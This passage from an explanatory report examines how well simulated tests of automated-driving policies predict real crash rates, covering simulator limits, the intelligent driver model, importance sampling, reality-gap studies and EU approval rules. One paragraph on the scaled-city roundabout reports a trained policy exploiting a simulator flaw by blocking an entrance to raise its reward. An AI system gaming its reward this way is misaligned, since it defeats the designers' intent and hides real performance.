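The hybrid controller that Rahmani and colleagues tested had no collisions in 1,000 simulated merges with one other vehicle, or in another 1,000 with two. What we can infer about real merging depends on how the simulated cars move and react, how often the same situations occur on real roads, and how high the crash rate could be while still plausibly allowing 1,000 merges in a row without a collision.

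### What Highway-Env, SUMO and CARLA leave out

Most of the experiments so far ran in one of three open-source simulators. The table draws on Farama's documentation for Highway-Env and on the descriptions in *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) and *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

| | Highway-Env | SUMO | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | Bicycle model without tyre forces | No detailed dynamics | Detailed dynamics |
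| Sensing | Policy receives positions and speeds directly | No sensors | Simulated cameras, lidar and radar |
| Occlusion | Only if researchers add it | Only if researchers add it | Follows from the 3D scene |
| Other drivers | Formulas for following, lane changes and priority | Formulas for following and lane changes, across a whole city | Built-in traffic that doesn't match real traffic statistics |

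According to the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, a car in Highway-Env accelerates exactly as the controller requests. Tyres never slip, so a wet road behaves like a dry one. These simplified physics also favour the MPC in the Delft experiment, because it plans with almost the same equations that the simulator uses to move the car. Its predictions of the car's motion are therefore nearly exact, which they wouldn't be in a real vehicle.

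Perception errors can't occur in Highway-Env's standard setup, because the Farama Foundation's code gives the policy the position and velocity of up to five vehicles directly. The option to see vehicles behind is off by default, although a merging policy depends mainly on traffic behind it.

CARLA simulates the vehicle's sensors, so a parked lorry can hide a cyclist from the policy. In SUMO, researchers have to add such obstacles themselves, as Kurzer and colleagues did at their intersections. However, Sun and colleagues consider the road users in physics simulators like CARLA unrealistic, so they use CARLA for the vehicle and its sensors and separate software for all other road users.

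### The intelligent driver model

Many simulated drivers follow the intelligent driver model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) presented it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. In its usual form, it sets a car's acceleration to

a [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

where the desired distance to the car in front is

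s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver wants, s is the actual distance to the car in front, and Δv is how fast that distance is shrinking. The constants are the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the time gap T, the standstill distance s₀ and an exponent δ, usually 4. On an empty road the last term disappears and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the car gets too close to the one in front, the last term grows and the car brakes.

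Farama Foundation's *Behavior* lists Highway-Env's default values as a = 3 m/s², b = 5 m/s², T = 1.5 seconds and s₀ = 10 metres. Suppose a car is travelling at its desired speed of 30 m/s when another car merges 60 metres ahead at 25 m/s:

s* = 10 + 30 × 1.5 + (30 × 5) / (2√15) = 74 metres

acceleration = 3 × [1 − 1 − (74 / 60)²] = −4.6 m/s²

At constant speeds, the cars would not collide for 12 seconds, yet the simulated driver immediately brakes at close to the comfortable limit. Drivers like this make merging easy for the ego vehicle. But the result depends on the constants. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) used maximum accelerations of 1.4 and 0.7 m/s². Setting the maximum acceleration to 1.4 m/s² in this example reduces the braking to 2.7 m/s².

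Treiber and colleagues list the absence of accidents among the advantages of the Intelligent Driver Model. In an emergency, its formula makes a car brake harder than necessary. If a car needs to brake at 8 m/s² to stop behind an obstacle and b, the comfortable braking rate, is 5 m/s², the formula gives about 8² / 5 = 12.8 m/s². An ordinary car can't brake that hard, and the formula includes no reaction time. This hardly matters in a study of traffic jams, but unless the simulator limits the braking, a collision test will leave out crashes caused by drivers who react too late.

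The IDM also accounts only for the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane, so a simulator needs other rules for vehicles that approach from the side. For lane changes, Highway-Env uses a formula called MOBIL. A car changes lane if its new follower wouldn't have to brake too hard and if the overall gain in acceleration, including a weighted share of its neighbours' gains and losses, exceeds a threshold.

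Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.regulation* contains a further Highway-Env rule for intersections. Twice a second, the simulator projects each pair of cars forward at constant speed for almost three seconds. If they would overlap, it sets the target speed of the car in the lower-priority lane to zero. The rule never stops an ego vehicle that chooses from a fixed list of manoeuvres. Other cars stop for that vehicle when it has priority, but if it goes without priority, the rule stops neither car. Changing one lane's priority could therefore change a policy's collision rate even if the policy stays the same.

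### One policy with four collision rates

The merge from the earlier gap calculation, in which the car behind gains 25 metres on the ego vehicle, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy pulls out less than 25 metres ahead of the car behind in 40 of 1,000 merges. The table shows how many collisions follow in four kinds of traffic.

| Drivers behind the ego vehicle | Collisions in 1,000 merges | Rate |
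|---|---|---|
| Always brake in time | 0 | 0% |
| Never brake | 40 | 4% |
| Replay recordings in which 10 of the 40 happened to slow down | 30 | 3% |
| Brake in time in 95% of cases | 2 | 0.2% |

The policy makes the same 40 mistakes each time. Human drivers would probably be closest to the last row, because braking in time is often easy. With a 15-metre gap, for example, the driver behind has to brake at only about 1.3 m/s² while the ego vehicle accelerates.

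Replayed traffic can also make a policy look safer than it is. If a recorded driver slowed to let another vehicle in, the ego vehicle gets the same gap even if it arrives later or behaves less predictably than that vehicle did.

Simulated drivers behave very differently across the published experiments. Those in the Honda experiments can brake for the ego vehicle, while those of Kurzer and colleagues never do. When Valiente and colleagues tested a single cooperating car, driving style alone changed the crash rate tenfold. A collision rate measured under one traffic model doesn't show how much the rate would change under another. Running the same policy with drivers who always yield and with drivers who never yield would at least give a range.

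### Exposure and the chance of a crash

A real crash rate also depends on how often a vehicle gets into difficult situations. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate as an expected value. Each possible scenario counts as 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, and its weight is the probability that it occurs in natural traffic. Grouping similar scenarios into situations gives

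crash rate per mile = Σ (times per mile that situation i occurs) × (chance of a crash in situation i)

Transfer experiments estimate how often a vehicle crashes in a given situation, and only for the traffic model that the researchers chose. They do not estimate exposure, which is how often a vehicle meets that situation. Rahmani and colleagues, for example, measured how often a vehicle crashes at an intersection that starts with ten other vehicles, but not how often a real car comes to such an intersection.

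Even a comparison between two controllers can depend on exposure. The hybrid's 21% reduction in collisions at the Delft intersection, compared with the MPC alone, gives equal weight to light, moderate and dense traffic. Suppose instead that 90% of real crossings have light traffic, 9% moderate and 1% dense. Then the rates are:

- **hybrid:** 0.90 × 5.2 + 0.09 × 17.2 + 0.01 × 32.2 = 6.6%
- **MPC alone:** 0.90 × 10.5 + 0.09 × 22.3 + 0.01 × 36.4 = 11.8%.

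The reduction is now 45%, more than twice the published figure, although the measurements are the same. In the densest merge traffic, the MPC alone had fewer collisions, so a vehicle's overall result would also depend on how many merges and intersections are on its routes.

A vehicle's exposure depends on how it drives as well as on the road, because its driving affects the situations it gets into. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a car cut in front of a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The automated vehicle braked to a complete stop and then moved off very slowly, and the driver behind failed to react in time and hit it. A more confident policy might have avoided that situation, so researchers can't assume that exposure measured with human drivers will be the same for an automated vehicle.

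### Collision-free merges and collision-free miles

If the true chance of a collision is p per merge, the chance of n merges without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 1,000 merges:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.003

Zero collisions in 1,000 merges rules out, with 95% confidence, a collision rate above about 0.3%, or one in 330 merges. For n merges without a collision, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

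That bound is far too high to show that a car is safe. Sun and colleagues put the crash rate of an average human driver at 1.86 per million miles. Suppose a car merges once every ten miles and crashes only while merging. To match the human rate, it could crash only once in about 54,000 merges, and researchers would need about 161,000 collision-free merges to show that it does.

The same reasoning works for distance. If crashes occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% with λ = 1.86 per million miles gives

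m = 3.0 / 0.00000186 = 1.6 million miles

A single crash during the test raises the required distance to about 2.6 million miles, and two raise it to 3.4 million. Even a car that crashes half as often as a human driver has only a 22% chance of completing 1.6 million miles without a crash.

Deaths are much rarer. Li and colleagues cite a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023. If each death were a separate event, a driving system would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

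Measuring a rate precisely takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Li and colleagues show that the relative error of the estimate is at least about 1 / √(Np), where N is the number of independent observations and p is the chance of a crash in each. Because Np is the expected number of crashes, reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 crashes. At the human crash rate, a car would have to drive 54 million miles to have that many.

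Such distances are no obstacle in simulation. At its average training speed, GIGAFLOW covered 1.6 million miles in less than half an hour, counting all its road users. But the difference between a simulated crash rate and the real one has two parts:

simulated rate − real rate = sampling error + model error

More simulated driving reduces only the sampling error. Suppose a policy crashes once per million miles in a simulator with attentive drivers, but would crash three times per million miles on real roads. A billion simulated miles would produce about 1,000 crashes and a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.06 crashes per million miles. The interval is narrow but excludes the real rate. Only comparisons with real driving can reveal the model error.

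### How TeraSim samples rare events

TeraSim is a traffic simulator that researchers at the University of Michigan and Isuzu designed to estimate crash rates. They built it on SUMO, which supplies the road network, traffic signals and traffic flow. They added a model of ordinary traffic calibrated with recordings of real driving.

They then added "adversities", hazards such as a driver who fails to yield or a pedestrian who runs across the road against a red light. Each has a triggering condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver might become inattentive when the car ahead is less than 20 metres away and at least 5 m/s slower. Sun and colleagues use crash records to set the probabilities so that accidents are about as frequent in the simulation as on real roads.

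At realistic frequencies, a simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. TeraSim therefore makes hazards more frequent and corrects for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Start from the natural distribution of scenarios, p(x), and choose a harsher distribution, q(x).
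2. Draw N test scenarios from q.
3. Run the vehicle in each and record I(x) = 1 for a crash or 0 for no crash.
4. Convert the results back to the natural crash rate.

The standard conversion gives each crash a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the test:

estimated crash rate = (1 / N) Σ I(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles of real driving, and a policy crashes in 20% of these cut-ins. They would then cause two crashes per million miles. A simulator that produces a cut-in every 100 miles would produce about 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes in 10,000 miles. Because cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the simulator as in reality, importance sampling counts each crash as 0.001. The estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 10,000, or two crashes per million miles, which matches the real rate. Without importance sampling, it would take about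 ten million simulated miles to observe 20 crashes.

When a crash involves several unlikely events, their weights multiply. If the simulator also makes inattentive following drivers 1,000 times as common, a crash that involves both events counts as one millionth of a crash. The method can therefore generate sequences such as Autoware's rear-end crash, which ordinary sampling would almost never produce. But if the harsher traffic contains too few crashes of some important type, a single one can have a very large weight and dominate the estimate.

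TeraSim uses reinforcement learning to decide when to make a hazard more likely. Sun and colleagues state that this speeds up crash-rate estimation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At that speedup, the 54 million miles needed to measure a human-level crash rate to within 10% would fall to between 540 and 54,000 miles.

### Autoware's crash rate

Sun and colleagues used TeraSim to test Autoware's planner in about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles. They describe this rate as about 2,000 times the human baseline of 1.86 crashes per million miles, or one every 540,000 miles.

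The planner received the true state of the traffic lights and positions of surrounding objects. Its crashes therefore can't be due to missed detections, and a complete vehicle with real sensors could crash more often. The test also ran in Autoware's default simulator, not in the more detailed CARLA system that the paper describes, so it provides little evidence about errors in vehicle dynamics.

The comparison with humans is valid only if simulated hazards are as frequent and severe as real ones, the roads are similar, and both rates define a crash the same way. Sun and colleagues don't say where the human figure comes from or which crashes it includes. If it comes from police reports, it is too low, because Li and colleagues note that such reports miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. Even after correcting for that, the planner's collision rate would be more than 1,000 times the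 human rate.

The definition of a crash could matter more. Li and colleagues describe a US study, SHRP2, in which about 3,100 volunteers drove 33 million miles in cars with recording equipment. The equipment recorded between 1,000 and 2,000 crashes, most of them minor, or 30 to 60 per million miles. If TeraSim counts every contact between vehicles as a crash, this is a fairer baseline, and the planner's rate is about 70 to 140 times higher rather than 2,000 times. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues put the number of SHRP2 crashes only in the hundreds, so this ratio is uncertain.

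The planner did badly in TeraSim's traffic compared with any of these baselines. Sun and colleagues don't test whether it would crash every 240 miles on a real road. A useful check would be to put a simulated human driver in the ego vehicle's place and estimate that driver's crash rate with the same method. If that rate were far from the human baseline, part of the planner's apparent disadvantage would come from the simulator.

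Autoware crashed often enough that its rate could be measured without importance sampling, since 24,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce about 100 crashes. Importance sampling matters far more for a planner whose crash rate is close to a human's. Small errors in the probability assigned to each hazard could also decide whether such a planner appears safer or less safe than a person.

### The crash tail

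Li and colleagues argue that even detailed simulators produce too few of the rare combinations of conditions that lead to severe crashes. Simulated drivers don't make the full range of human errors, even when researchers add random variation. Simulators also usually vary physical conditions independently, though real dangers often occur together.

As an invented example, suppose the road is slippery 10% of the time, visibility is poor 5% of the time, and 1% of drivers brake late. If these are independent, all three coincide once in 20,000 cases. But rain causes both slippery roads and poor visibility. If visibility is poor during 40% of slippery periods, and 3% of drivers brake late in those conditions, all three coincide about once in 830 cases. A simulator that treats them as independent would produce this combination only 1/24 as often as it should, even though each condition has the right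 overall frequency.

They also criticise validation by total distance. A simulator may log millions of miles and match average traffic statistics without ever producing the combinations of conditions that cause fatal crashes.

Importance sampling is a partial solution because it can compensate for the rarity of dangerous conditions. Half the tests can combine a slippery road, poor visibility and a late-braking driver, and the results are then weighted to reflect how often that combination occurs in normal driving. Li and colleagues nevertheless include importance sampling among the methods that leave critical cases under-represented.

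Both positions are defensible because "under-sampling" can mean two things. Importance sampling solves the problem if the traffic model gives a hazard the right probability and the simulator hasn't produced it yet. If the model's probability is wrong, the method reproduces the error. In the example above, the weights would restore the model's rate of one case in 20,000, and the estimate for this type of crash would still be 24 times too low. A hazard missing from the model has a natural probability of zero, so any crash it caused would have a weight of zero however often researchers simulated it.

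Li and colleagues propose learning from near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are far more common, so researchers can estimate the combined rate of the two much more precisely than the crash rate alone. To convert the combined rate into a crash rate, researchers need to know how often a near miss becomes a crash, and Li and colleagues warn that a time to collision between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds has no clear relation to crash risk.

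In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make simulated crashes more realistic. They found that two existing crash generators often had other vehicles accelerate into the ego vehicle, whereas drivers in real crashes usually brake before impact. Such generators can also produce too many crashes of one type, so a planner might do well simply because the test contains few of the conflicts it handles badly.

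The CrashSim system starts from a recorded traffic scene, finds a real crash that began in a similar way, and guides the simulated vehicles towards a comparable sequence of events. It uses US crash statistics to choose the mix of crash types. In tests of five planners, the differences between them were larger in more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes created with CrashSim than in ordinary recorded scenes.

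However, the mix of crash types comes from human drivers, and an automated vehicle may fail in other ways. For example, Autoware's hesitant restart could lead to more rear-end crashes than a human driver would have. Every scene in the collection is also dangerous by design, so a planner's results show how well it handles a dangerous situation once it has developed. Calculating a crash rate per mile would also require knowing how often the vehicle meets each situation per mile driven.

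## Comparing simulated driving with real driving

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. This gap can give testers false confidence if the simulator hides failures that a real vehicle would have, or cause false alarms if it produces failures that don't happen in reality. Engineers may spend months trying to fix these false alarms.

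### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator whose drivers react instantly can make an unsafe policy look safe. For example, suppose a policy merges at 20 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s², 10 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. A simulated driver with no reaction time avoids a collision by braking at 3 m/s², so the policy passes. If a real driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks from 10 metres to 1 before braking begins. Avoiding the collision would then take braking of 30 m/s², which no ordinary car can manage.

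A roundabout entry can produce the opposite error. The policy pulls out from rest 14 metres ahead of a circulating car travelling at 8 m/s, which never brakes in the simulator. That car would close 16 metres before the ego vehicle matched its speed, so they collide. A real driver with the same one-second reaction time could avoid the collision by braking at only about 0.6 m/s², roughly the effect of lifting off the accelerator. The collision is a false alarm, although the policy still pulled out in front of a car that had priority.

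The same simulator can make both errors, and they can cancel out in the average. In a hypothetical example, researchers run 1,000 merges both in simulation and on a test track.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 940 | 10 |
| Fails in simulation | 20 | 30 |

The failure rate is 5% in simulation and 4% on the track, and the two give the same result in 97% of merges. But the simulator misses a quarter of the real failures (10 of 40), and 40% of the failures it reports are false alarms (20 of 50). Agreement can easily be high if most of the merges are easy. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that publish all four numbers and separate routine scenarios from those close to the line between pass and fail.

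A stricter pass mark, such as a larger minimum gap, reduces false confidence but adds false alarms. Missing a real failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so a tester may accept more false alarms, but can judge the trade-off only if both types of error are reported.

### Leading traffic into a model roundabout

In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues (2019) took policies trained in SUMO and ran them on small physical cars without further training. The cars drove around the University of Delaware's Scaled Smart City, a 1:25 scale model town.

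A group of four cars entered a single-lane roundabout from the west, went all the way round and left to the west. A group of three entered from the north and also left to the west, so the two routes conflicted. One network set the acceleration of the leading car in each group, and the cars behind followed the IDM. In simulation, the network learned to slow the western leader until the northern group had gone through, similar to the way ramp meters (traffic lights on motorway ramps) hold vehicles back.

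The task was therefore to time the arrival of two groups rather than judge a gap. On the model, a hand-written rule made cars at the northern entrance wait whenever a car on the roundabout was close enough to hit them.

The reward favoured high speeds and penalised cars for standing still or crawling. Without those penalties, the policy exploited a flaw in the simulator by blocking one entrance so that traffic on the other route could go very fast. The cars held up behind the blockage didn't lower the reward because they hadn't yet appeared in the simulation.

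Jang and colleagues trained one policy with exact information and another with random noise added to all its observations and accelerations. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s for speeds, 0.1 m/s² for accelerations, and 44 metres for the leaders' positions and their distances from neighbouring cars. Jang and colleagues say that such large position errors produced a policy that "plays it safe". In simulation the two policies ended with almost the same reward.

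On the model roundabout, the policy trained without noise caused collisions, some of which became pile-ups. It also often mistimed the western group, so the northern cars cut it in two. The policy trained with noise slowed the western group consistently and did nothing dangerous. The two policies had earned similar rewards in simulation, so judging by those rewards alone would have given false confidence in the policy trained without noise.

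| | Average speed (m/s) | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cars follow the IDM | 0.26 | 15.71 | 23.99 |
| Leaders trained without noise | 0.22 | 15.68 | 20.62 |
| Leaders trained with noise | 0.23 | 14.81 | 18.68 |

Compared with ordinary traffic, the noise-trained policy cut the average travel time by about 5% and the longest by 22%. The policy trained without noise cut the longest time by 14% but hardly changed the average. Ordinary traffic had the longest average time despite having the highest average speed, probably because its travel times varied more. A few very slow cars raise the average time more than they lower the average speed.

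These figures come from three trials of each learned policy and one trial of ordinary traffic. The researchers lined up the cars the same way each time, and they describe the test as relatively limited. They don't say how many collisions the noise-free policy had.

### The follow-up with adversarial training

The same researchers repeated the experiment with more trials and more varied traffic in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019). They varied the number of cars in each group and released the groups after random delays of up to one second in the west and four seconds in the north.

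They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to make the driving network fail. At each step, this adversary could slightly alter the driving network's accelerations and 20 of its observations, and it earned reward whenever the driving network lost reward. The adversary is trained to find the most damaging errors, which random noise rarely produces.

Chalaki and colleagues trained seven policies, one without noise, three with random noise and three with an adversary. The noise or adversary disturbed the policy's actions, its observations or both.

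| Training | Average time (s) | Time saved | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars follow the IDM | 23.6 | | 47 | 0 |
| No noise | 22.8 | 3.5% | 32 | 0 |
| Random noise, actions | 23.1 | 2.4% | 37 | 0 |
| Random noise, observations | 23.0 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Random noise, both | 25.8 | −9.2% | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary, actions | 22.1 | 6.4% | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary, observations | 21.4 | 9.6% | 26 | 10 |
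| Adversary, both | 22.1 | 6.3% | 29 | 0 |

The first experiment's main finding did not recur. The policy trained without noise had no crashes in 32 trials and was slightly faster than all three policies trained with random noise. Under the policy trained with noise in both actions and observations, which had worked best before, the western leader held back so long that traffic moved more slowly than with no learned policy.

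Several changes between the experiments could explain this. The follow-up used groups of varying size in training, so even its noise-free policy was trained in more varied traffic. It also allowed braking of 3 m/s² instead of 1, penalised jerky driving, used PPO instead of TRPO, and added five times as much noise to the accelerations but less to the positions. No comparison isolates any one of these changes, but how much the added noise helps probably depends on what else the training varies.

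Chalaki and colleagues claim that the adversarial policies saved the most time. But the policy with the shortest travel time also had all 10 crashes, which they describe as catastrophic accidents between the two learned cars. In simulation, the trained policies had consistently learned to hold one group back for the other, so learning the intended behaviour did not guarantee safety on the model.

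The difference between 10 crashes in 26 trials and none in 32 is too large to attribute to chance. The differences in travel time are less certain, because most are under two seconds and group sizes varied between trials. With no crashes in 32 trials, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%.

### What small cars leave out

The model town has delays, friction and imperfect motors, which the simulator represented badly or not at all. But the model town still lacks much of what makes a real roundabout dangerous.

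Motion-capture cameras, rather than sensors on the cars, tracked every car to within a millimetre, and a central computer passed the positions to the policy. No car was hidden behind another, and the policy always had the number of cars waiting at each entrance. A real car would need roadside sensors or radio links to get the same information.

The following cars were physical, but the IDM set their speeds, as it had in training. The experiments therefore can't show how human drivers would react to a car that slows down for no obvious reason as it approaches a roundabout, and some drivers might overtake it.

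Tyre grip matters much less at this scale. If the model runs in real time, dividing distances by 25 also divides speeds and accelerations by 25, so braking at 3 m/s² becomes 0.12 m/s². Whatever the size of the car, tyre grip limits braking to roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road. A real car braking at 3 m/s² uses almost 40% of that limit, and the model car uses about 1.5%. Rain that halved the grip would matter to the real car, but the model car would still be far from sliding.

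A test on small cars can still reveal that a policy depends on perfect timing, as the first experiment did, but a good result is weaker evidence that the policy would work on full-size vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that small-scale physical tests don't by themselves show that results transfer to full-size vehicles, and only one of the studies they reviewed investigates whether a small vehicle is a suitable substitute.

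### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work since 2018 on the reality gap in testing automated vehicles. From 4,195 publications they selected 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it.

Most of the studies (179, or 76%) try to reduce the gap, while the other 56 only measure it. Common methods include making simulated camera images look more realistic and connecting real vehicles or sensors to a simulation. But an improvement over the old simulator doesn't show that the remaining gap is acceptable. For example, more realistic images won't help a merging test if the simulated drivers still brake instantly.

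The review groups the main measurements into four types: sensor or perception software output (107 studies), the automated vehicle's behavior (96), its physical motion (37), and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies use more than one type, including nine that use at least three and three that use all four.

A study that claims only to simulate lidar accurately can reasonably compare only lidar measurements. But to show that a simulated test gives the right result, researchers have to trace how a difference in the simulation affects the vehicle's behaviour and, in turn, the test result.

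For example, suppose a real camera system reports a circulating car's position 0.3 seconds late, a delay that the simulator leaves out. At 8 m/s, the car is then 2.4 metres closer than reported. If the policy enters only when the gap is at least 24 metres, the delay makes no difference when the car is 40 metres away. When the car is 22 metres away, the reported gap is 24.4 metres and the policy enters. By the earlier calculation for roundabouts, that leaves a headway of 0.75 seconds, which fails a test that requires one second but passes a test that only counts collisions.

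Driving decisions make up a small part of this research. Nine of the 235 studies concern the transfer of driving policies from simulation to reality, and only three test a system that includes a decision-making or planning policy. Perception is the most common subject, with 84 studies on it alone, compared with 15 on the behaviour of other road users. That behaviour may matter more than perception in a merge, since the outcome often depends on whether the driver behind makes room.

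The review may undercount work on policy transfer, because its search required terms related to testing or validation and it excluded papers only about training. It includes neither of the scaled-city papers. It also leaves out company reports, so its counts describe only the academic literature.

### Which parts of a test were real

A test can combine real and simulated parts, so Lambertenghi and colleagues classify six components separately:

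- **scenario:** the road and conditions such as weather
- **actors:** other road users and their behaviour
- **perception:** the sensors and the observations they provide
- **localisation:** the estimate of the vehicle's own position
- **actuation:** steering, braking, throttle and vehicle dynamics
- **control:** the driving software and the computer that runs it.

They call a component "mixed" if it combines real and simulated elements in one run. "Real" includes recorded data, so it doesn't always mean that a vehicle drove in the experiment. The table applies their scheme to some of the experiments described so far, which they didn't classify themselves.

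| Experiment | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localisation | Actuation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft intersection and merge | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Honda recordings of a T-junction | Real | Real | Real | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Scaled-city roundabout | Real, at 1:25 | Mixed | Real, by motion capture | Real, by motion capture | Real, at 1:25 | Real |
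| Parma roundabout | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

The Honda test used T-junction recordings of real drivers, who couldn't react to the ego vehicle. The scaled-city test used physical cars that did react, but according to a formula. Real drivers reacted to the ego vehicle only in Parma, where Capasso and colleagues ran their roundabout policy in city traffic.

The networks in the Honda recordings, the scaled city and Parma had all trained on the type of road they were tested on, so none of these experiments tested how a policy trained on one interaction type handles a real example of another. The evidence for transfer between intersections, merges and roundabouts therefore comes from simulators and, for motion predictors, from recordings.

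Starting real-world tests at a merge would be dangerous. One safer option is to drive a real car on an empty test track while software adds virtual traffic to what it senses. This is one of the most common ways of narrowing the gap between simulated and real driving in the 2026 review, with 28 studies using a real vehicle in the loop on the road and 21 using mixed reality. Because the car's brakes, tyres and computer are real, the test would reveal a policy that relies on unrealistically quick acceleration. The virtual drivers would still need a traffic model, and the policy could still exploit the model's mistakes.

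### Repeating simulated failures

Researchers can look for false alarms by repeating scenarios that failed in simulation with a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that simulated failures may only partly carry over to the matching physical vehicle. In one of them, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical vehicle with its digital twin, a virtual copy of the vehicle and its surroundings. Their review also describes work by Fremont and colleagues, who specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle.

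Repeating only the simulated failures in real driving can't reveal false confidence. In the invented example of 1,000 merges, a researcher who repeated the 50 simulated failures would find all 20 false alarms but none of the 10 hidden failures, which are among the 950 merges that passed. A random sample of 50 passes would have about a 40% chance of including at least one hidden failure. Testing passes that came close to failing would probably find hidden failures sooner.

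Running the same test in several simulators costs less than running it in a real vehicle. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and those results can differ from those in real driving. Even one simulator can give different results on repeated runs. Comparing simulators helps testers find scenarios where the result depends on how the simulator was built.

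Agreement between simulators is harder to interpret because they may share the same mistakes. If two simulators each miss 20% of real failures and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of real failures are missed by both. But if both use the IDM for the other drivers, they may miss almost the same 20%, and the second simulator adds little. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two methods that combine simulators, digital siblings and MultiSim, but warn that the reported benefits don't show that agreement between simulators means agreement with physical tests.

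### Using the correlation between simulated and real results

A simulator can be wrong on average and still be useful if its results rise and fall with the real ones. Sim2Val, a 2025 method that Lambertenghi and colleagues describe, uses this correlation to improve estimates of real performance. It relies on a statistical technique called control variates, which in its basic form works like this:

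1. Run a small number of tests both on the road and in simulation.
2. Run many more tests in simulation only, drawn from the same mix of situations.
3. Correct the road result for how unusual the small sample was.

estimate = real average + β × (simulated average over all tests − simulated average over the paired tests)

The factor β reflects how strongly real results change with simulated ones. Suppose a vehicle fails 5% of 200 real merges. In simulation, it fails 8% of those same merges but only 6% of 100,000 others, so the 200 were apparently harder than usual. With β = 0.5, the estimated real failure rate is 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 8) = 4%.

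The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between paired results. With the best choice of β and a very large number of simulated tests, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so about a fifth as many road tests give the same precision. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91%, which reduces the road tests needed by only about 9%. The paired tests also have to represent the roads that the estimate is about, because pairs from intersections can't correct a simulator's errors at merges.

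A high correlation over several types of road can also hide poor agreement on each of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two planners have these collision rates:

| | Simulated rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner A, roundabouts | 2% | 3% |
| Planner B, roundabouts | 3% | 2% |
| Planner A, merges | 10% | 11% |
| Planner B, merges | 11% | 10% |

The correlation across the four pairs is 0.97, yet the simulator ranks the wrong planner first on both roads. The correlation is high only because merges are harder than roundabouts in both simulated and real driving. To find out which planner is safer, a developer needs a separate comparison for each interaction type, with enough planners to tell a real ranking from chance.

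The 2026 review includes 132 studies that directly compare simulated and real results. It classifies them by what they measured and which components were real, so its counts don't show how many made the comparison separately for intersections, merges and roundabouts.

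## How regulators and operators use simulation as evidence

A developer can choose its own simulator, traffic model and pass mark, so a regulator has to decide how much a simulated result should count. The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) accepts simulated tests of fully automated vehicles only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible, and it also requires physical tests. The regulation governs type approval, in which an authority certifies a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

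The main change since then came in March 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited production of self-parking cars possible. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The regulation did not change the rules on simulation or the list of road tests.

### The operational design domain

An approval applies to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving system may drive. These can include weather, time of day, road type and geographical area. For example, an ODD might cover one city's streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h and without snow.

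The manufacturer sets the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave the ODD and come to a safe stop at the boundary. The vehicle therefore has to be able to detect each limit before crossing it. For example, "intersections with fewer than ten other vehicles" would be a poor limit, because the vehicle might already be in the intersection before it had counted them.

The ODD also determines what a manufacturer has to demonstrate. If it excludes motorways, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the vehicle can join one. A developer whose policy handles intersections but fails at merges could therefore apply for approval on roads without ramps, and wouldn't need the policy to transfer.

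### Separate tests for junctions, roundabouts and merges

Under the EU regulation, approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and may leave out only those that fall outside the ODD. The table lists the tests that concern the three interaction types.

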